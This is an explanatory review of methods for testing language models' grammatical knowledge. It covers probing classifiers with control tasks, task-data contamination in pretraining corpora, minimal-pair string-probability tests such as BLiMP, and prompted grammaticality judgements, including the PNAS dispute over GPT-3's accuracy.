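# Testing language models for linguistic knowledge by their behaviour, and the problem of task data in pretraining corpora

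## What is being measured, and how labelled data can get in the way

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. One way to find out how much grammar such a model has learned is *behavioural probing*, in which researchers examine the probabilities it gives to sentences, the judgements it returns when asked, and the labels it attaches to words. This requires no access to the model's internal states. However, the web text that models learn from includes sentences that linguists have already labelled with the right answers. A model that labels verbs correctly may have learned about verbs from ordinary prose, or it may have learned the labelling exercise from worked examples.

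A model gets nearly all its linguistic knowledge from *pretraining*. Developers feed it a huge body of text, the *pretraining corpus*, and repeatedly adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it assigns a slightly higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The training procedure includes no rules about nouns or verbs. But a model that tracks whether a subject is singular will be better at predicting *heads* rather than *head* after *the official*, so learning some grammar improves prediction.

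After pretraining, a model can often do a new task from instructions or a few solved examples (*demonstrations*) in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. In The Gradient's *What Do LLMs Know About Linguistics?*, Terra Blevins gives the example of a prompt that asks for the English translation of "Je te verrai demain.", which the model completes with "I will see you tomorrow". A prompt that short cannot teach French, so Blevins reasons that almost all the knowledge must already be in the weights, which makes prompting a way to measure it. But Blevins also shows that small changes in the wording of a translation prompt can change the output drastically, so a model's failure on one prompt is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

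### Classifiers and prompts

The more common method is to examine the model's internals. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Holmes*, reviewed 274 studies of linguistic knowledge in language models and found that 74% used a *probing classifier*. To build one, the researcher runs sentences through a model whose weights stay fixed, saves the vector (a list of numbers) it computes for each word, and trains a small second model to predict a property such as part of speech from that vector. If the second model does well on new sentences, the vectors presumably contain information about that property.

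But the small model was trained on thousands of labelled sentences, and may have learned to tag words on its own. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of the word *walk*. A classifier can learn to label the vector for *walk* as "verb" by recognising the word, without using anything the language model encodes about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of classifier on these nonsense tags. No grammar could help with that task, so success had to come from memorising words. They then computed

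selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear classifier given vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model, reached 97.2% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so the two classifiers looked equally good on the real task alone. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed its accuracy on real tags and raised its selectivity to 16.6. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents this subtraction as the way to put a classifier's accuracy in context.

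Behavioural probing needs no trained classifier, but its results are sensitive in the way Blevins describes. Waldis and colleagues think this drawback outweighs the benefit. Their benchmark, also called Holmes, applies linear classifiers to the last layer of 59 models, using 208 datasets. They argue that prompting mixes knowledge of grammar with the ability to follow instructions. As evidence, they used both classifiers and prompts to rank models on BLiMP, a set of *minimal pairs* (two sentences that differ in one controlled way, which makes one acceptable and the other not). The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.05), and most of the prompting scores fell below chance.

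Scores below chance are good evidence that the prompts were failing, but weaker evidence that the classifiers measure the right thing, since a model's vectors can contain a distinction that the model never uses when it generates text. Waldis and colleagues ran control tasks and found an average selectivity of 0.31, where a perfect score is 1, but to save computation they ran them only on models of up to 200 million parameters. Their criticism also applies mainly to prompts that contain instructions. Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences directly is also behavioural probing, and it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

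Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tried to join the two approaches. They turned each labelling question into a string, placed it after a prefix, and read the answer from GPT-2's next-token probabilities, with one new symbol for each class and GPT-2's weights held fixed. They ran the same procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, so any success there would have to come from the probe. On part-of-speech tagging, the prompt scored 94.28% with the real model and 13.14% with the random one, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag. A neural-network classifier scored 94.01% with the real model and 47.89% with the random one, so by this measure the prompt learned far less of the task itself than the classifier did.

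Hand-written prompts worked badly on GPT-2, so Li and colleagues used a prefix of 200 trainable vectors and fitted it on labelled data, which left the worry that the probe was learning the task itself. The same model reached 94% with this prefix, which shows that a prompt can fail for reasons other than the model's lack of knowledge. On Hewitt and Liang's random-tag task, the prefix scored 74.48%, higher than either classifier, which would make it the least selective of the three probes. Li and colleagues answered that this score fell to 7.66% on the random-weight model, so accuracy on a control task depends on the model's vectors as well as on the probe. The prompt does best of the three on the random-weight check and worst on the random-tag check, which seems a reason not to rely heavily on either.

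Prompting a model in plain words, with a handful of demonstrations, trains nothing, but labelled data can still affect the result through pretraining. As Blevins points out in The Gradient, if the corpus contained tagged sentences, the model has had supervised training on a task that its users assume it has never seen. Hewitt and Liang knew exactly which labelled sentences their classifier was trained on and could scramble the labels. Pretraining data is harder to check, because the labelled sentences are scattered through more text than anyone can read, and for many models the corpus is secret.

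### What the labels look like

The tasks are old ones in computational linguistics, and a single sentence can illustrate them. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) uses the example "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad."

| Word | Part of speech | Chunk | Named entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.N. | PROPN | B-NP | B-ORG |
| official | NOUN | I-NP | O |
| Ekeus | PROPN | I-NP | B-PER |
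| heads | VERB | B-VP | O |
| for | ADP | B-PP | O |
| Baghdad | PROPN | B-NP | B-LOC |
| . | PUNCT | O | O |

*Part-of-speech tagging* gives each word its grammatical class, such as PROPN for a proper noun or ADP for a preposition or similar word. *Heads* is harder to tag because in another sentence it could be a plural noun. A tagger that uses only each word's most common tag will get some words like this wrong.

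*Chunking* splits a sentence into short, non-overlapping phrases. Here "U.N. official Ekeus" is one noun phrase (NP), and *heads* is a verb phrase (VP) by itself. *Named entity recognition* picks out names and sorts them into organisations, persons, locations and a miscellaneous class. Both tasks concern spans of words, so the table uses *BIO tags*, which turn a span into one label per word. B marks the first word of a span, I marks a later word in it, and O marks a word outside any span. *New York*, for example, would get B-LOC and then I-LOC. The files behind CoNLL-2003's *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)* follow an older variant, in which B appears only when two spans of the same type touch, so *Baghdad* is tagged I-LOC there. Anyone searching a corpus for the tags needs to know which variant was used.

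The part-of-speech tags in the table come from Universal Dependencies (UD), a community project that annotates many languages with one scheme, including a fixed list of 17 part-of-speech tags. Its products are *treebanks*, collections of sentences annotated with grammatical structure. The May 2026 release, Zeman and colleagues' *Universal Dependencies 2.18* (2026), holds about 2.3 million sentences. Universal Dependencies' *CoNLL-U Format* sets out the file layout, with one word to a line and ten fields separated by tabs. For *heads* the line would be:

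`4  heads  head  VERB  VBZ  Mood=Ind|Number=Sing|Person=3|Tense=Pres|VerbForm=Fin  0  root  _  _`

From left to right, the fields are the word's position, the word itself, its dictionary form, its UD tag, a finer tag specific to English, its grammatical features, the number of the word it depends on (0 here, because the main verb depends on nothing), and the name of that relation. The last two fields are empty here. Ordinary prose doesn't use this format, but a model that has seen many such lines could have learned from them that the UD tag belongs in the fourth field and which tag to put there.

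### Four ways a corpus can give help

Suppose a researcher tests a model on the Ekeus sentence, but the pretraining corpus already contained that sentence with its tags, perhaps because somebody had uploaded the test file to a code-sharing site. This is called *test-set leakage*. The model could repeat the tags from memory, so its score would not measure how well it handles new sentences. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) regard such an experiment as completely invalid.

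*Task-data contamination* is the presence of labelled examples of the same task, from any source, in the pretraining corpus. Test-set leakage is its extreme case. *Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure* (Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer, 2022) reports labelled treebank text in the Pile, the public corpus used to train GPT-NeoX. One line tags the German word *und* ("and") as CCONJ, a coordinating conjunction. That line contains no information about Ekeus, but a model trained on thousands of such lines may tag new English sentences well. Its score is then a fair measure of how well it tags, but weaker evidence that it needed only a few demonstrations and otherwise relied on its general knowledge of language. Searching the corpus for test sentences will not detect this problem. The effect can be large. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch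 and Gormley (2024) gave GPT-2 Large extra pretraining on summarisation data and found that related examples from outside the test set helped about as much as the test items themselves.

In *source-text overlap*, the corpus contains the test sentence but not its tags. This may have happened with the Ekeus sentence, because the English CoNLL-2003 data are Reuters news stories from 1996, and the organisers distribute only the annotations, for copyright reasons. The overlap usually does little harm to a tagging test because the text doesn't contain the answer, though Sainz and colleagues mention Wikipedia as an exception, since its link markup shows where many names begin and end. The overlap is more serious for tests that compare probabilities. These tests treat the probability of the sentence itself as the model's answer, and if the model has read the acceptable sentence of a minimal pair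 word for word, that can raise the sentence's probability whether or not the model knows the grammar. Palavalli and colleagues do not generally count unlabelled test text as contamination, but they make an exception for tasks whose input and output are the same.

Finally, the corpus may contain *descriptions of the task*, such as a tagset manual or an annotator's handbook. Blevins and colleagues quote a line from a question-and-answer site that explains DET as "determiner, e.g. a, an, the". This line gives the model the label's meaning and a few examples, so if the model then uses DET correctly before the label appears in any demonstration, nobody can conclude that it worked out the meaning from the prompt. This does little to weaken the claim that the model can recognise determiners in new sentences.

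*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that the field has no unified definition of contamination, and two of the more careful attempts to define it classify the same cases differently.

| Exposure | Sainz and colleagues | Palavalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set leakage | Annotation contamination | Contamination |
| Labelled examples from outside the test set | Annotation contamination, if they come from the benchmark's own training or development data | Prior task understanding, which is not contamination |
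| Source-text overlap | Raw text contamination | Usually transductive learning, which is not contamination |
| Task descriptions | Guideline contamination | Prior task understanding, which is not contamination |

Much of the disagreement comes from different purposes. Palavalli and colleagues ask whether information about a test's own answers inflates the score, and for that purpose training on other tagged sentences is legitimate preparation. They grant that it may break the assumption behind a "zero-shot" result, which is that the model had no training data for the task. Anyone who wants to know what a model learned about grammar from ordinary text has to treat those other tagged sentences as a problem, whatever they are called.

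### The question

The question is whether the model would show this knowledge if it had read only ordinary text, such as novels, news and forum arguments, without treebank files, tagged examples or tagset manuals. The boundary is slightly unclear, because a school grammar book is prose but also teaches the categories, and few people would fault someone for learning the word *verb* from one.

To tag *heads* correctly, a model needs two kinds of knowledge. It must treat the word as the same sort of thing as *walks* and *sleeps*, and it must know that this sort of thing is called VERB. A model could plausibly learn the grouping from ordinary text, because the grouping helps with prediction. The label has to come from labelled data and manuals in the corpus or from the demonstrations in the prompt. A high score alone doesn't show where the label came from. Finding labelled data in the corpus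 doesn't settle this either, because a model trained on that data may not have needed it.

The direct test would be to remove the labelled data from the pretraining corpus, retrain the model and compare the two versions. Blevins and colleagues concede that training costs too much to do this for the large existing models that people prompt, and that no experiment on a finished model can completely control for labelled data in its pretraining corpus.

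## Comparing the probabilities of sentence pairs

The oldest behavioural test still in use involves no labels. A researcher runs both sentences of a minimal pair through the model and checks which gets the higher probability. A treebank in the pretraining corpus can't directly supply the answer, because the model never has to label a word as a noun or a verb. But the acceptable sentence may get the higher probability only because it, or part of it, is common in ordinary text.

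Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens, each computed from the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole sentence, its *string probability*. The product soon gets very small, so researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(s) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(w_N | all earlier tokens)

Here w₁ to w_N are the tokens of the sentence s. The model passes a pair if

log P(good) > log P(bad)

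and its accuracy is the share of pairs it passes, so guessing would score 50%. For models such as BERT, which fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides, researchers hide each word in turn and add up the log probabilities of the hidden words.

Take "The keys to the cabinet are here." and the same sentence with *is*. This table uses invented probabilities.

| Part of the sentence | With *are* | With *is* |
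|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | 0.00000005 | 0.00000005 |
| are / is | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| here | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| . | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Product | 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Natural logarithm | −24.45 | −24.86 |

The sentence with *are* scores 0.41 higher, so the model passes. At the verb, *are* was three times as probable as *is*, but *here* was twice as probable after *is*, which halved that ratio. If *here* had been four times as probable after *is*, the model would have failed the pair despite getting the verb right. Some researchers therefore compare only the two probabilities at the verb. In *BLiMP*, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) tried both methods and found broadly similar scores overall, although one model, Transformer-XL, did much worse on agreement under the whole-sentence method.

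### From one verb to 67,000 pairs

The example is hard because *cabinet* is singular and stands right before the verb, so a model that used only the nearest noun would choose *is*. Linguists call such a noun an *attractor*. In 2016 Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg built agreement pairs by changing the number of the verb in sentences from English Wikipedia. They found that attractors made LSTMs, a type of recurrent neural network, much less sensitive to agreement errors.

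Changing a verb's number tests only agreement. Marvin and Linzen (2018) generated sentences artificially, which let them also test reflexive pronouns and *negative polarity items*, words like *ever* that need a negative or similar context. Their test has about 350,000 pairs, according to *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), but a vocabulary of under 200 items.

BLiMP (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs) covers far more of English grammar. It has 67 types of contrast in 12 categories, with 1,000 pairs of each type. Warstadt and colleagues wrote a template for each type, and a script filled the templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. They kept the two sentences of a pair equal in length and almost identical in wording, so that length and word frequency would not decide the result. To check the pairs, 20 people each judged five pairs of every type. The majority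 chose the intended sentence 96.4% of the time, and individuals 88.6%.

| | All pairs | Subject–verb agreement | Negative polarity items | Islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 61.2% | 60.3% | 45.5% | 57.2% |
| LSTM | 69.8% | 80.1% | 51.7% | 46.6% |
| GPT-2 | 81.5% | 89.0% | 78.9% | 70.6% |
| Individual humans | 88.6% | 90.9% | 88.1% | 84.9% |

The non-neural 5-gram model predicts each word from how often that word followed the previous four in 3.1 billion tokens of text. *Islands* are phrases that a question word cannot move out of, so "Which is John fixing bikes?" is unacceptable.

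Later models have closed much of the gap with humans. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, collected BLiMP results from 25 papers and found that the best model matched or beat humans in 7 of the 11 categories they compared. The average score across weak and strong models was only 72%. Agreement was the easiest area, with median scores above 85%, while the medians for islands, quantifiers and negative polarity items were below 75%. Beating the human score is less impressive than it sounds, because that score comes from individual crowd workers, who often disagree with the majority.

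Results in other languages vary. On *UrBLiMP* (2025), a set of Urdu sentence pairs, Llama-3-70B averaged 94.73% accuracy. *BLiMPPI* (2026) covers polarity items in 33 languages. Gemma-3-27B did best on it, but Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters only matched the smallest Goldfish models, each trained on 100 MB of text in a single language.

### Message and grammaticality

An old objection to this method is that being probable and being grammatical are different things. Noam Chomsky's 1957 example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which nobody had any reason to say but which English speakers recognise as well formed. Leivada, Dentella and Günther add that people can judge one sentence by itself. If probability reveals grammaticality, they argue, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and there should be no need to compare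 pairs.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, accept that the two things differ and work out when a comparison is still informative. They suppose that a speaker starts with a message m and then words it either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s adds up all the ways it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

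where the sum runs over every message and both values of g. Suppose also that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, that errors happen at a small rate ε, and that an ungrammatical string usually comes from the message of a grammatical string close to it. For a grammatical string s and a version s′ of the same message with one error, this gives approximately

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + c

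where c is roughly constant and depends on how many different errors are possible and how probable the neighbouring messages are. Subtracting one line from the other removes log P(m). What remains is the cost of the error, which is the part that reveals something about grammar.

If the two sentences have different messages, the message terms don't cancel, and the difference between them can easily outweigh the drop in probability caused by the error. For example, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge". People write about one moon far more often than about several, and "The moon emerge" looks like a mistaken attempt to write about one. The two strings differ by only one letter, so sentences with similar wording can still have different messages.

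Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. One is that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, since the sentences share a message, and that the correlation should weaken as their meanings diverge. They measured distance in meaning with a separate sentence-embedding model, and the results largely fitted the prediction. This is fairly weak support, though, because two sentences with nearly all their words in common would have correlated probabilities under almost any theory, including one in which the model only counts word sequences.

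They also predicted that the gap in log probability within a pair would correlate with the gap in how acceptable people find the two sentences. It did in both English and Chinese, based on people's ratings of each sentence separately. This is better evidence because the ratings are independent of the model. In English the relationship was weaker for loosely matched pairs, as the theory predicts, but the Chinese data showed no clear sign of this.

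If probability depends on the message as well as the grammar, we should also find that no probability threshold cleanly separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when unrelated sentences are pooled. GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of the pairs, but on the pooled sentences the AUC never exceeded 0.75. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means no separation.) Correcting for sentence length helped somewhat. The critics expected this overlap too, so it doesn't settle the dispute, but it means that a model could have learned the grammar even if no threshold separates the two groups. Hu and colleagues think that asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical is a worse test, since the answer also depends on whether the model has learned what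 "grammatical" means.

### Looking for grammaticality inside the model

Another response to the objection is to look for grammaticality in the model's internal states and check that it isn't just probability under another name. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, did this with 25 models of 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They ran grammatical and ungrammatical sentences through each model, took the vector at the final punctuation mark, and averaged each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

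θ = mean of grammatical vectors − mean of ungrammatical vectors

After the vectors are centred, the probe classes a new sentence x as grammatical if θ · x > 0. It uses only two averages, so it is much less able to learn the task by itself than an ordinary probing classifier.

Li and Kim computed θ from example sentences in a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. They counted the probe as successful on one of BLiMP's 67 sets if it beat probes fitted on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. The probe succeeded on 13.4% of the sets for the smallest model and 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. Directions fitted on one grammatical phenomenon usually worked on others. The probes detected no difference at the word just before the error, as expected, since both sentences could still be grammatical at that point.

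To separate the signal from probability, they refitted θ on grammatical sentences from the least probable 20% and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable 20%. A probe that detected probability would then learn to treat improbable sentences as grammatical. Accuracy on new sentences barely changed, falling by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model. Implausible sentences lowered accuracy by only about one point on average.

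This is good evidence that the models encode something close to grammaticality and distinct from string probability. However, even the successful English probes averaged only 66.6% accuracy in the five strongest models. Li and Kim also concede that pretraining text may include papers about grammaticality, such as the BLiMP paper, so the models may have learned the direction partly from linguists' examples of ungrammatical sentences, not just from ordinary prose.

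A model's predictions also may not depend on a direction found in its vectors. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained probes to recover sentence structure from 32 models and found that the probes' accuracy did not predict the models' BLiMP scores. Switching off parts of a model tests more directly whether its predictions depend on them. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found the 1% of units that responded most differently to good and bad sentences of each BLiMP type, and set them to zero. Accuracy on new pairs of that type fell by 7.61% on average, against 1.68% when random units were set to zero. The drop ranged from 0.76% in DeepSeek to 20.91% in Gemma.

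### Frequent word sequences

Even a perfectly matched pair can have an easy answer. Suppose a model has learned nothing but which words tend to follow which. It will pass "The dogs bark" against "The dogs barks", because *dogs bark* is a common sequence and *dogs barks* is a rare one. A sequence of n words is an *n-gram*, and the simplest way to predict from n-grams is to divide two counts:

p(word | previous four words) = count of all five words together ÷ count of the first four

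If the five-word sequence never occurs in the corpus, the model falls back on a shorter one.

The cabinet example shows the strength and the weakness of this method. A model that only counts pairs of words will fail, because *cabinet are* is rarer than *cabinet is*. A 5-gram model's context includes *keys*, so it may pass if its corpus contains "keys to the cabinet are". The corpus may well contain that phrase, since it is a stock example in papers on agreement.

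Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, argue that much of BLiMP can be solved with shortcuts of this kind. In four of its six types of subject–verb pair, the subject is right next to the verb, and the 5-gram model scored close to the neural models on these. On the other two types, which have an attractor, it scored far below chance. They also wrote a simple rule for each of BLiMP's 67 types, using only word positions and the presence of particular words or endings. The rules averaged 84.35%, higher than GPT-2's score.

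Those rules show that a model could do well on BLiMP without much grammar, but not that any model does, since the people who wrote them had seen the test. The 5-gram result is more informative about real models. Placing an adjective between a determiner and its noun, as in "that nice man", lowered the 5-gram model's accuracy by 35 percentage points on average, but the neural models' accuracy by only 3 to 5. Attractors lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 22 points, yet it stayed above chance where the 5-gram model was consistently wrong. So the neural models had learned something that works across intervening words, although Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that "agree with the leftmost noun" would be enough.

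In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined how much of models' behaviour n-gram counts explain during pretraining. Using over 1,400 saved checkpoints, they compared the probabilities that the models gave to words in natural sentences with n-gram probabilities from the same training corpora. They left out sentences that occurred in those corpora.

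Early in training, the models' predictions mostly matched how common each word is. They then came to resemble two-word counts, then three-word counts, and so on up to five, while moving away from the shorter counts. The order was the same in transformers and two other architectures. Larger models moved further from the short counts than smaller ones. Word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the models' log probabilities when this share peaked early in training. It then fell, but stayed above half even in the largest model, which had 12 billion parameters.

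That is a lot, and it makes the memorisation objection more serious for small models and early checkpoints. But the probabilities from a model with perfect grammar would also track n-gram counts closely, since most of the text used for those counts is grammatical. The study also used ordinary sentences rather than minimal pairs. In a pair with an attractor, counts of short sequences favour the ungrammatical sentence. Such pairs are the ones that matter for distinguishing grammatical knowledge from memorisation, but they could account for only a tiny part of the variance.

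### Nonsense and templates

Chomsky's sentence suggests avoiding the problem by testing the model on sentences that nobody would write. Templates produce such sentences almost by accident. BLiMP's script, for example, produced "Sam ran around some glaciers", which a model is unlikely to have read. Warstadt and colleagues argue that the oddness does no harm, because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues are less sure, since implausible meanings can affect people's judgements of grammar even when they are choosing between two sentences.

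A new sentence can still contain common word sequences. If a template puts *dogs* next to *bark*, that sequence is still there however strange the ending is. A thousand sentences from one template also share one structure, so a model may be able to pass them all with a single shortcut. BLiMP's pairs with *that* and *what* may be an example. The models mostly passed when the bad sentence wrongly had *what*, and failed when it wrongly had *that*, as in "Brett knew that many waiters find." A general preference for *that* would produce the same pattern without any knowledge of the rule. Warstadt and colleagues use this case to warn against drawing conclusions from one type of pair.

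Invented words are a stricter test, because no sequence containing them can appear in the corpus. Warstadt and colleagues say such a test is needed to show that GPT-2 has a concept of number that doesn't depend on particular words. Graichen and colleagues report that performance on agreement often gets worse with rare or invented words, which suggests that it depends partly on familiar vocabulary. Li and Kim have not yet tested their grammaticality direction on invented words.

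Sentences generated from templates are also only guaranteed to be new until they are published. BLiMP has been public since 2019, so pretraining data drawn from more recent web text may include its items. Because the benchmark contains both sentences of every pair, training on it could raise both probabilities, and it isn't obvious whether the score would rise or fall. One check is to replace words in the items with synonyms, which keeps the grammatical contrast but means the items no longer match the published text.

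## Asking the model to judge sentences

A researcher can compare string probabilities only if the model's developer makes them available, and many developers don't. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, report that OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Without these probabilities, a researcher can instead ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. Researchers call this a *metalinguistic prompt* because it requests a judgement about language. Linguists have long asked people the same question, so the method also makes it easy to compare people and models.

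The drawback is that the model must also have learned what "grammatical" means. It has to learn this from text about grammar, which also contains many sentences already marked as right or wrong.

### Correcting for bias in the answers

The simplest prompt shows one sentence and asks for "Yes" or "No". The researcher can let the model write its answer, or read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Either way, a model may lean towards "Yes" whatever the sentence is. Suppose it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for "The keys to the cabinet are here" and 0.8 for the version with *is*. Taken at face value, it accepts both sentences and gets one of them wrong. But it is less sure about the bad one, and a score based on the pair can pick this up. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, counts a pair as correct if

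log P(Yes | good) + log P(No | bad) > log P(Yes | bad) + log P(No | good)

Here the model passes because 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 is greater than 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. A constant bias towards "Yes" cancels out in this comparison.

A *forced-choice* prompt shows both sentences and asks which is better, 1 or 2. Now the model may prefer the answer "1" regardless of what it stands for. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ask twice, with the sentences in both orders, and average the preference for the good sentence:

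Δ = ½ [ log P(1 | good first) − log P(2 | good first) + log P(2 | good second) − log P(1 | good second) ]

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.9 when the good sentence comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, then Δ = ½ (2.20 − 0.85) = 0.67. The positive result means the model prefers the good sentence, even though it answered "1" both times. If it had given "1" a probability of 0.9 in both orders, Δ would be zero.

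Other studies handle order less thoroughly, which affects their results. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, also use both orders, but they score each answer separately and average the two scores. The model in the example would get one answer right and one wrong, so a strong preference for "1" would keep its score at 50% even if it could tell the sentences apart. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, randomize the order and attribute part of their forced-choice prompt's poor performance to a preference for one of the two letters.

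### The dispute in PNAS

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) used the yes/no question with no such correction in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in December 2023. They gave three OpenAI models 80 sentences and asked of each, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" There were five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each of eight phenomena. These included agreement with an attractor, the order of adverbs, and *centre embedding*, in which one clause sits in the middle of another, as in "The cake that the boy who the dog chased dropped was delicious." They tested each model on each sentence ten times, which produced 2,400 answers.

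| Model | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (GPT-3) | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3) | 55.6% | 89.1% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75% |

Always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. No model beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The second model accepted nearly all the grammatical sentences, but also the great majority of the ungrammatical ones. The models changed their answer from one presentation of a sentence to the next about a fifth of the time. Dentella and colleagues gave the same sentences to 80 native speakers, ten for each phenomenon. The speakers did far better than the models on the ungrammatical sentences, changed their answers less often, and became more accurate with repetition.

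The instability is hard to interpret because the models ran on default settings, which let them choose words partly at random. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* that whether a model repeats its answer depends largely on the *temperature*, the setting that controls this randomness. Randomness doesn't explain the low accuracy, though. When Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose to 85%.

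They expected the objection that the models had not understood the question, and gave two replies. The first was that the interface shows a warning when a model can't carry out a request, and no warning appeared. This is weak, since a model can misunderstand a question and answer anyway. The second was that if defenders of the models can dismiss any test that works for people, nobody can ever refute the claim that models have human-like language. This argument is better, but it fails if there is another test that the models could fail.

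Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) proposed such a test in the same journal, in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the relevant grammatical feature, and checked which had the higher string probability. Accuracy was at or near 100% for every phenomenon except centre embedding, where people had also done badly (47.1%). Across individual items, the more probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the more often people had accepted it, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 for the two GPT-3 models.

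Hu and colleagues also questioned the labels. In the original data, 43% of people accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the first study had labelled ungrammatical. The task had also differed slightly between people and models, because people pressed one of two keys while the models could write anything. Hu and colleagues therefore reran the prompts with the same instructions people had seen. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then outperformed people, even when scored against the original labels. The two GPT-3 models stayed near chance, although text-davinci-003 was no longer biased towards "yes".

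On the same grammatical contrasts, the GPT-3 models scored close to chance when prompted for a judgment but nearly perfectly by the other method. A low score on the prompt therefore can't show that a model lacks the distinction.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, answered that the retest had changed the task. People had judged single sentences, while the models only had to rank two, and more than half of the sentences were new. They also applied their threshold argument to the retest's data. The best possible threshold on probability classified only 60% of sentences correctly for one GPT-3 model and 58% for the other, about the same as the original prompts.

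The 2025 analysis of string probability by Hu and colleagues predicts this overlap, because the sentences convey different messages. The reply is still right that ranking two sentences is a different task from judging one, but the rerun prompts were about single sentences, and GPT-4 did better than people on them.

Leivada and colleagues also objected to that result. In the retest, the model had to answer C for correct or N for incorrect. One answer read "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and the retest counted it as correct. The reply quotes only this case. If there were many more like it, the scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would be too high. The near-perfect results from string probabilities would not be affected, because they don't involve coding answers.

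### Why asking is harder

The retest relied on earlier work by Hu and Levy, who had compared the two methods in four experiments. The six models they tested are now old and mostly small. Three were versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three were from OpenAI's GPT-3 family.

| Experiment | Direct measurement | Metalinguistic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | Probability of the true word | Ask what word comes next |
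| Compare two last words | Which word is more probable | Ask which word is more likely |
| Judge one sentence | Which sentence of a pair is more probable | Ask whether it is a good English sentence |
| Compare two sentences | Which sentence of a pair is more probable | Ask which sentence is better |

The first experiment tests next-word prediction. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model gives some probability to *are* and some to *is*. A prompt can quote the same words and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that carried out this request perfectly would give *are* and *is* the same probabilities as before, so any difference must come from asking through a prompt.

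Direct measurement matched or beat prompting in nearly every case. The two methods also agreed less as the prompt became less like plain word prediction. Their results correlated more weakly for judgements about sentences than for predictions of words, and more weakly when the prompt put more text between the sentence and the model's answer.

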